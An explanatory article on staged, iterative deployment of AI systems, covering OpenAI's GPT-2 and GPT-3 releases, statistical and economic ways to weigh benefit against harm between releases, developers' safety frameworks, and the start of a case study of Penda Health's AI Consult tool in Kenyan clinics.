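# Iterative deployment of AI in high-stakes settings: weighing benefit against harm from one release to the next

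## What iterative deployment is and where it came from

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in stages and drawing on what developers learn from real-world use to shape the next release. The stages may be successive versions of one product or a series of new systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has stated it as a principle, and companies that build medical software and driverless cars use related approaches.

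The case for iterative deployment begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it cannot predict every way people will use or abuse its products. But the people who use an early release bear the risk of faults that testing missed.

That risk is small if the product writes poems. A setting is high-stakes when a fault can cause injury, death or another irreversible loss, or when the harm can reach many people before anyone notices. A wrong dose of medicine fits that description, and so might a general-purpose model that helped criminals break into thousands of computers. Withholding a system can also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. The decision to release therefore depends on the comparator, meaning what people would have used or done without the AI system.

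### One round of the cycle

Suppose a company has built a program that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The company starts with pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing the program before anyone outside the testing group uses it. It asks the program questions with known answers and pays people to try to make it fail. Then it opens the program to a limited group, such as the patients of two clinics.

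The company then begins post-deployment monitoring, measuring how the program behaves in use and what effects it has. Pharmacists might count the wrong answers, a process measure that shows how the work is going. The company might also count patients who fall ill after taking a wrong dose. This is an outcome measure, which shows what happens to people. Outcomes matter more, but they appear slowly and in small numbers, so a company may have little except process measures when it decides what to do next.

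If monitoring turns up a fault, the company corrects it or withdraws the release and restores an earlier version (a rollback). If the results look good, it adds more clinics and keeps measuring. The last step, which distinguishes iterative deployment from a slow product launch, is to apply what the company has learned to the next system, through new test questions, better training data, or rules that nobody would have thought to write beforehand.

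The reason to start small is to limit exposure, the number of uses or people a release reaches before someone finds a fault and stops it. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, two clinics that together ask 500 questions a day will get, on average, one dangerous answer in 20 days. A national launch that draws five million questions a day will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers even if the company pulls it after two days.

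But there is about a 37 percent chance that all 10,000 answers at the two clinics are safe, in which case the company finds nothing wrong and expands a faulty release. Keeping a trial small limits the damage from a rare fault but also makes the fault easier to miss.

### Ways to stage a release

Staged release means widening one system's reach step by step. A developer can publish a small version of a model before a large one, admit invited users before others, or deploy the system in one hospital or city before the next. The developer can also raise the system's autonomy, so that the system first drafts answers for a person to approve and only later sends them itself. Besides widening reach, raising autonomy removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

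Whether a rollback is possible depends largely on where the model runs. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Hosted models are near the middle. They stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor how people use them and cut off a user. Models that people can download are closer to the open end. Anyone who downloads a model gets its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the developer has no reliable way to recall a copy.

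A developer can lose control of a model's weights before it plans to release them. In 2022, Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. For models with public weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore concentrates on precautions that take effect before release or that keep working in copies of the model. It recommends staged release, access for vetted researchers, and downloads only for approved users.

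The form of release does not determine how many people a model reaches. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Beyond Release* that anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at its original precision takes at least $300,000 worth of graphics processors. A model with secret weights and an easy chat interface can have far more users, including malicious people with few computer skills.

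### GPT-2, released by size in 2019

OpenAI's first staged release was of GPT-2, an early large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text and produces text in reply to text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned to predict the next word by training on eight million web pages. About half of its samples on familiar subjects were reasonable, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

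OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it had chosen correctly. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped at best to gain time for a discussion.

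The February announcement contained no timetable for the larger versions, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" for the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each one to study its effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance on withholding the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the exercise, covers four releases:

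| Month in 2019 | Version open to everyone | Larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI held them back |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners received the two largest |
| August | 774 million | Partners went on studying the largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | None left |

(OpenAI's first posts counted the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million.)

In May, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed in deciding when to release the next larger version: how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others would publish something similar, how people had used the model so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It did not set a threshold for any of these factors.

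The findings from the summer were not very reassuring. In August OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had shown people GPT-2 articles alongside real ones from the New York Times. In one group 72 percent judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the real ones, although a person had chosen the samples, as a propagandist would. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. A useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while the accuracy of existing methods was in the low to mid 90s.

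By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text. OpenAI said this was too low for a detector to work alone, but released the model anyway. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and shown that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. In new credibility scores from Cornell, people gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final gain of 0.19 points as a reason to go ahead. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

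That last finding deserves less weight than it may seem to, because anyone could download the smaller versions and run them unobserved. OpenAI was relying on public discussion and whatever other traces it could find, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Most of what it learned in those nine months came from experiments during the pauses, and little came from watching people use GPT-2. OpenAI also could not have taken back a version once people had copied it, though staging by size let it stop before releasing the next size up.

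*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the pauses allowed time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models. It also identifies a weakness in the partnerships. A developer that picks its own early testers can drop them, so testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results. As a remedy, the paper proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

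### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI changed its method with its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back, while the model stays on those servers. OpenAI gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

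OpenAI now staged release by number of users, starting GPT-3 as a private beta, a trial for invited customers. Nine months after the API's launch, more than 300 applications were using the model and it produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list in the countries it served, which it said progress on safeguards had made possible (OpenAI, 2021).

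This arrangement let OpenAI see what people were doing with its model and stop them, which it could not do with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which describes the results, is the best early evidence that developers learn things from deployment that they fail to forecast. The company had prepared for political disinformation and malicious software. It detected and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes ranged much more widely than disinformation campaigns. Some were promoting dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies.

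OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. But a pilot study of longer texts showed that the caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material might be the greater danger.

OpenAI also applied the lessons to later models, which distinguishes iterative deployment from a slow launch. It had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. After finding that standard academic tests did not match the misuse it was seeing, it built its own classifiers (programs that sort text by kind) to detect hate speech, self-harm and other prohibited content. It then used them to clean the training data for new models.

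Still, the 2022 account supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its summary. OpenAI wrote that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it published no comparison and was still looking into whether it could share statistics on incidents. It blocked hundreds of users, but that count doesn't show how many others escaped detection. A skilled disinformation team would presumably take more care to avoid detection than someone selling dubious medical products, so the cases OpenAI caught may not be representative. The account is good evidence that people misused GPT-3 in unexpected ways, but not that the expected kinds of misuse were rare.

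### OpenAI's 2025 statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, after more than six months of safety work on the finished model, and described the release as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. In early March 2025, it turned this approach into a general theory in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which concerns the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can.

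OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, when systems that solved toy problems would give way to systems that changed the world. In that case, developers could learn little from today's systems and could at most practise by handling them with exaggerated care. It said it now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

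The company claimed that iterative deployment lets it learn how its systems fail and how people misuse them, gives society time to adapt, and lets people use AI sooner.

Only the first of these depends on progress being continuous. Time to adapt depends on progress being slow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very advanced AI, published a reply by one of its staff that makes this point. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* notes that OpenAI also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from the world of the 1500s. Progress that fast could outpace any legislature even if it were continuous.

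Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment suits developers who release often and change little each time, because learning works best in small steps. He added that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a great deal from earlier ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI partly concedes that such learning has limits when it calls the lessons of earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Critics doubt that lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones at all.

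OpenAI also made an exception in case a model's risks one day became unacceptable even relative to its benefits. The company would then look for ways to reduce those risks, and would probably test the model in secure settings meanwhile. It might release the model only into constrained environments or only to trusted users, as developers did with some powerful models in 2026. Or it might keep the model to itself and release tools the model had developed.

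OpenAI left the decision about what counts as unacceptable to its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Six weeks later it changed the policy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said that it would release no model above "medium risk", but under the new version it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Whether this exception applies depends partly on what the least careful competitor releases. The wider field has no settled standard either, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the inconsistent way developers decide what risk to accept as an unsolved problem.

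### Brundage's objection

The 2025 statement used GPT-2 as its example of the old way of thinking, in which AGI would arrive suddenly and therefore called for exaggerated caution. Within days, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, wrote on X that most of the document was good but that it rewrote history. Brundage argued that the release was an early instance of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution had come from a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

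Brundage also argued that a decision should be judged by the information available at the time. He granted that, in hindsight, publishing the full model at once would probably have done no harm, but said this did not make it responsible given what people knew in February 2019 (TechCrunch, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025).

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI cited fake news, impersonation and spam as its reasons at the time, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. But the record is more complicated than Brundage's account in two ways. First, OpenAI initially withheld the larger models with no schedule for releasing them, and introduced the staged plan three months later in an update Brundage co-wrote. Second, one of OpenAI's motives was to practice for the future. By November, other groups had released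 models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its stages to give developers of "future powerful models" a complete test case.

In 2019, many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter urging full release, as well as an article opposing it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue for long without considering how its releases might be misused. Some of those involved have since had second thoughts. In remarks reposted by the programmer Simon Willison in 2024, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He stood by the announcement's advice that governments should monitor how AI spreads and affects society.

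OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked for comment, but its text exists in two wordings. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI had treated GPT-2 with caution "disproportionate" to its apparent power, and Brundage attacks that word in his post. The passage now has "outsized" instead and reads that OpenAI "initially" did not release the model. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference. "Initially" allows for the releases that followed, but the passage still uses GPT-2 as its example of a mistaken approach.

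Brundage worried more about future decisions. If the lesson of GPT-2 is that the people who worried were alarmists, the next person inside a company who wants to delay a release will need, in Brundage's words, "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Early releases seldom supply such evidence, since a developer makes them early because it does not yet know what the dangers are. thezvi supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025 on the condition that a developer use what it learns partly to work out when to stop. GPT-2's staged release had met that condition at least in principle, since OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

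## How benefit and harm can be weighed at each release

A developer that is thinking of widening a release has to compare time saved, illness avoided, injuries caused and knowledge that pays off only later. One formula puts them together:

Value of a stage = exposure × (benefit per use − harm rate × severity) + value of information

The harm rate is the share of uses that cause harm, and severity is how bad one such harm is, measured in the same units as the benefit. The developer counts only improvement over the comparator as benefit, and only harm that the comparator would have avoided as harm. For a program that answers patients' questions about their medicines, the comparator might be a leaflet, a call to a pharmacist or a guess.

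The value of information from a stage is how much it improves later decisions. It is zero if no finding would change the next decision. For example, a company that intends to expand regardless of what its monitors report gains nothing from monitoring.

A fault keeps causing harm until someone notices it and withdraws the release. The total harm is roughly uses per day × harm rate per use × severity × days until withdrawal. A developer can therefore limit the damage from an unknown fault by admitting fewer users, noticing faults sooner, or making the release easier to withdraw.

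Waiting also does harm if the bracketed part of the formula is positive, because each day of delay denies that gain to everyone who would have used the system. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have made this argument about driverless cars.

### The price of a cautious week

Suppose each answer from the medicine program is worth $1 to a patient. The program may have a fault that makes one answer in 10,000 cause $20,000 of harm, such as a hospital stay. If it does, the expected harm is $2 per answer, so each answer does $1 more harm than good on average. Without the fault, patients gain $1 per answer. The company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the fault is absent.

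A release could launch to everyone at once and produce 300 million answers a week, or it could first spend a week in a closely watched stage of 30,000 answers and launch to everyone only if nothing goes wrong.

If the program is sound, the cautious week means losing almost $300 million of benefit. There is a 20 percent chance that it is faulty, so the expected cost of waiting is about $240 million. A full launch of a faulty program loses $300 million a week until the company withdraws it, so the expected loss from launching fully is $60 million a week. The small stage has a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault, so it avoids about $57 million of that expected weekly loss.

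On these invented numbers, the small stage is worth the delay only if a fault in a full launch would go uncorrected for more than about four weeks. That could easily happen if pharmacists check every answer in the small stage but nobody does after a full launch. But if doctors would report the harm within days and the company could switch the program off at once, the week's delay would do patients more harm than good. The four-week threshold would change with different figures for benefit, severity or the chance of a fault, and a developer rarely knows any of these well.

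### What a clean trial can rule out

If a fault occurs in one use in 10,000, the chance that a single use goes well is 0.9999, and the chance that 1,000 uses all go well is 0.9999 raised to the power of 1,000, or about 0.90. A test of 1,000 cases will therefore miss the fault about 90 percent of the time.

When a test finds no harm, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true harm rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n uses without harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 cases that finds no harm rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate of the fault in the example.

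To have a 95 percent chance of seeing that fault at least once, the company needs about 30,000 uses and should expect about three of them to cause harm. A rarer fault takes more uses to find, but the expected number of harms is still about three. This is a good reason to test as much as possible before release with invented patients, whom a wrong answer cannot hurt.

Suppose that all 30,000 uses go well. The company can then be fairly confident that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the total harm also depends on how far it expands next. At 300 million uses a week, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still mean almost 30,000 harms a week.

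The same arithmetic can guide how large the next stage should be. After n uses with no observed harm, the upper bound on expected harms in the next M uses is about 3M/n. If the company makes each stage ten times as large as the last, the bound stays at about 30 harms per stage. If it jumps from 30,000 uses to 300 million, the bound is 30,000. A fault that causes harm in about 1 use in 10,000 would cause about 11 harms in total over stages of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 uses, and the chance of seeing no harm in any of the three stages would be about 1 in 66,000.

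These figures hold only if the uses are independent, later users resemble earlier ones, and monitors notice every harm. But 30,000 questions from 300 patients may cover the same few medicines, and patients at a third clinic may take a drug that nobody at the first two takes. If monitors notice only one harm in ten, the chance that a stage of 30,000 uses reveals the fault drops from 95 percent to 26 percent. To get back to 95 percent, the company would need 300,000 uses, which would cause about 30 harms.

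### Two economic models of how fast to adopt

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) weigh the benefit and harm of a new technology across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

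Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. If μ is the probability that there will be a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

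A sector should switch to a new technology once the extra output from switching now exceeds the expected loss from disaster. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives now (μλ), times the chance that the sector could not switch back (η), times the harm of being stuck with the new technology rather than free to use the old one.

Adoption should therefore start slowly and usually speed up later. In the example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

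A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large. That damage also grows faster, and when future gains are growing quickly, a short delay gives up little of their total value. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement should speed up adoption.

The exact number of decades doesn't deserve much weight, because the example assumes that the two technologies start out equally productive, so a sector gains nothing by switching on the first day. Acemoglu and Lensman also got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

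Their finding about companies is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, and firms may adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax on use, set separately for each sector, could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen, and let firms in other sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

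*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. A planner acting for society chooses how much to adopt in each of two periods.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology does damage of 3, and that there is a 35 percent chance that it is harmful. (These numbers are invented.) Ignoring learning, the planner expects a small loss, since 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, and should not adopt. But if adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully, find out, and keep the technology only if it proves safe. If gains in the second period count for 90 percent of gains in the first, that option adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which easily covers the expected loss. Full adoption is worthwhile until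 the chance of harm reaches about 49 percent. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error. This one follows from the payoffs in the draft.)

If adoption cannot be undone, the planner should adopt only about 46 percent in the first period. This gives some chance of discovering the harm while leaving less of the economy stuck with it. With a 25 percent chance of harm, a planner who could not learn would adopt fully, but one who could learn but not reverse adoption should stop at about 78 percent and wait for more evidence.

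Gans sets out how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the harm before learning anything:

| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | An optimist slows down; a pessimist may speed up |
| By waiting or laboratory work | No change | An optimist slows down; a pessimist makes no change |

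The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because much of the difference comes from their assumptions about reversibility. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero, and under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. Gans's optimist would also become cautious if no sector could switch back.

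Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption may help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans concedes that laboratory tests can work well for drugs and building materials, because the test resembles later use. These tests work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as students may when AI can write their essays. In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary carried by the Oman Observer, Gans recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and reforms that would make adoption easier to reverse.

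That is close to the argument for staged release, but both models assume that a single unknown fact, fixed from the start, determines whether the technology is harmful, and that once people learn it they know it for good. This doesn't describe a series of AI systems, because each new system can introduce a fault that the last one did not have.

### Consent, containment and the ability to stop

The formula adds gains and losses together regardless of who receives them or whether those people agreed. It also needs numbers that may not exist when a technology is new. Van de Poel (2015) starts from those two problems in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is an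 experiment on society, even if nobody intended one.

Medicine already has rules for experiments on people. Van de Poel examined three sets of them (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) and adapted their requirements into 16 conditions for new technologies:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors data and risks while protecting privacy. Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked in, and avoid undermining resilience. |
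| Do good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect autonomy | The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. |
| Be just | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, people get compensation. |

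The main difference from medicine is consent. A doctor running a drug trial can ask each patient to agree, but the developer of a new technology may be unable to identify everyone it will affect. If everyone affected had to agree, one person could veto the technology however large the benefit to everyone else. People may also be unable to give informed consent because nobody knows the risks yet. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body. Since a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a minority, the conditions on withdrawal, influence, vulnerable people and fairness are meant to protect individuals.

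Van de Poel deliberately sets no minimum ratio of benefit to risk, because calculating one would take knowledge that nobody yet has about an experimental technology. The conditions are therefore most useful when a company cannot estimate the harm rate well enough to use the formula, since it can still limit exposure, watch closely and keep the ability to stop.

A company acting alone can meet some of the conditions more easily than others. It can scale up slowly, but it cannot give itself democratic approval. A patient can withdraw simply by no longer asking the medicine program questions, but withdrawing is nearly impossible for a pedestrian in a city where a company is testing driverless cars.

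### Harm that is irreversible, slow or new

Learning from release works if the harm appears in time, if the developer can stop or repair it, and if the lesson still applies to the next system. The main objection to iterative deployment is that the most serious risks from advanced AI may not meet all three conditions.

Slow harm is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the fault in the medicine program damages patients' kidneys, and symptoms take six months to appear. A one-week stage would end with no reported harm. By the time doctors saw the first cases from a full launch, the program would have caused about 780,000. The company could extend the small first stage to six months, but if the program was sound, patients would have lost six months of benefit.

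If a release causes irreversible harm, noticing the problem afterwards may not help. OpenAI wrote that it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". In a reply, the MIRI author argues that science does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone, and that theories built on past observations can also predict what would happen. The author adds that a company which believes its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't, rather than expect critics to prove that it will.

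When the possible harm is enormous, a release is worthwhile only if the harm rate is extremely low. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low takes an enormous number of uses without harm. If a harm can happen only once, observing it comes too late to prevent it.

Harm of a new kind is a problem even if it is reversible. thezvi argues that there have already been "phase changes" between models, and that existing precautions may stop working or no longer match the threats at future ones. Precautions may well fail at the same time as the danger grows, because one can cause the other. thezvi also warns that AI is improving exponentially, so a developer that responds only to effects it can already see will respond too late.

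A model's clean record is statistical evidence about the next system only to the extent that the two are alike. Suppose a model has had 300 million uses without harm, which bounds its harm rate at about 1 in 100 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that its successor has a new fault that harms one use in 10,000, the successor's expected harm rate is at least 1 in a million, or 100 times that bound. The developer therefore has to start again with a small stage, even after a perfect record.

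OpenAI's response to critics is that each system resembles the last. If so, new faults should be less common at each step, and serious failures are more likely to appear first in mild forms. The company's recent experience gives some support to both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a more capable model revealed new failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved its safeguards before restoring it. The tests designed around earlier models were inadequate, as critics would expect, but OpenAI found the problem during a small, closely watched stage, before it widened access.

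Gradual progress between releases helps less with the other two problems, slow harms and irreversible ones. It does not make slow harms appear sooner or irreversible harms reversible. A developer that releases its next model before a slow harm appears may repeat the fault that caused it. Gradual progress helps only if milder failures come first and the developer recognises them and is willing to stop.

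The two sides agree more about current models than about future ones. thezvi, who accepts iterative deployment for current models, thinks a developer can responsibly move faster with hosted models than with open ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company might one day have to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone would recognise the point at which such a change is needed before passing it.

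### How developers decide what risk to accept

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess catastrophic risks and when they will hold back a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses.

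OpenAI sorts models into tiers according to what they can do, or help someone do, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then judges the risk that remains after safeguards by the scale and probability of harm. If that risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, it treated the model as if it had.

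OpenAI does not give a number for the acceptable probability, and its test does not include benefits. The threshold for severe harm also fits accidents and attacks better than widespread small harms. The faulty medicine program would cause 30,000 harms a week in separate conversations. Each would fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, but together they would cost $1 billion in less than two weeks.

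A release test could reasonably leave out benefits, because a company that sells a model has an incentive to overestimate them, and the people who would die in an attack may never have used the model. But such a test doesn't count what people lose when a useful system is withheld. A developer could address both concerns by setting a fixed limit on catastrophic risk and weighing benefits against harms only for releases that fall below it.

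OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions benefits, but as a reason for having safeguards. OpenAI says it will use safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm in order to "unlock the beneficial uses" of its models. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that this standard is almost uninformative, because it would be right for any dangerous capability. The policy covers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It would therefore not cover a new kind of harm that nobody yet knows how to measure.

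OpenAI's choice of baseline can matter as much as the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for judging whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, so later releases by rivals cannot make a new model look harmless. By contrast, the *Preparedness Framework*'s exception for matching a rival's critical-risk model raises the baseline to whatever a rival has already released.

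*Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keeping catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels". In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says its overall aim is to make sure that, from the perspective of the world at large, the benefits of its models "exceed their costs". This is closer to the formula, and it could justify accepting more risk from a more useful model. It also leaves the estimates of both benefit and harm to a company with a commercial interest. Since February 2026, the policy has also provided for reports that quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026).

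The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, considers benefits most explicitly. It begins with the benefits of open models, such as outside scrutiny, research, offline use and wider access to AI. It then weighs these against marginal risk, the risk that openness adds to what already exists. Because a developer cannot recall public weights, the framework calls for more conservative capability limits for open models than for hosted ones.

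*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies several weaknesses in how developers apply such limits. Some treat a capability threshold as a point to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards. Developers often leave no safety margin for testing errors. They also tend to judge each risk separately and seldom explain how they decide whether the total risk is acceptable. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

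AI developers can also change their limits between releases. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and 30 percent went unidentified even by a lenient standard. The accounts omitted or were unclear about 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Someone comparing two releases from the same company therefore cannot assume that the company held both to the same limits.

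## AI Consult: three versions of a checking tool in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during patient visits. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it as clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians but leaves the final decision to them. Penda has released three versions of its checking tool since 2019. Researchers have studied the last two closely enough to see what changed between releases and whether patients were better off.

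Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. The baseline for AI Consult is therefore a busy clinical officer who may have no senior colleague to ask.

### From fixed rules to a button

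Penda's first tool, introduced in 2019–2020, was a set of non-AI decision trees in the electronic medical record that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI (2025), reports that adherence to guidelines rose within 12 months from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. But the tool did little to improve history-taking or diagnosis, and many patients did not fit any of the decision trees.

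An LLM can respond to free text about almost any condition. In February 2024, Penda released version 1 of AI Consult. When a clinician clicked a button, the tool sent the visit notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model. The clinician could ask for a full consultation, a summary or a treatment plan.

Soon after the release, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess the remaining case. The team found no harmful advice, but by the rule of three, 99 cases without harm rule out only harm rates above about 3 percent.

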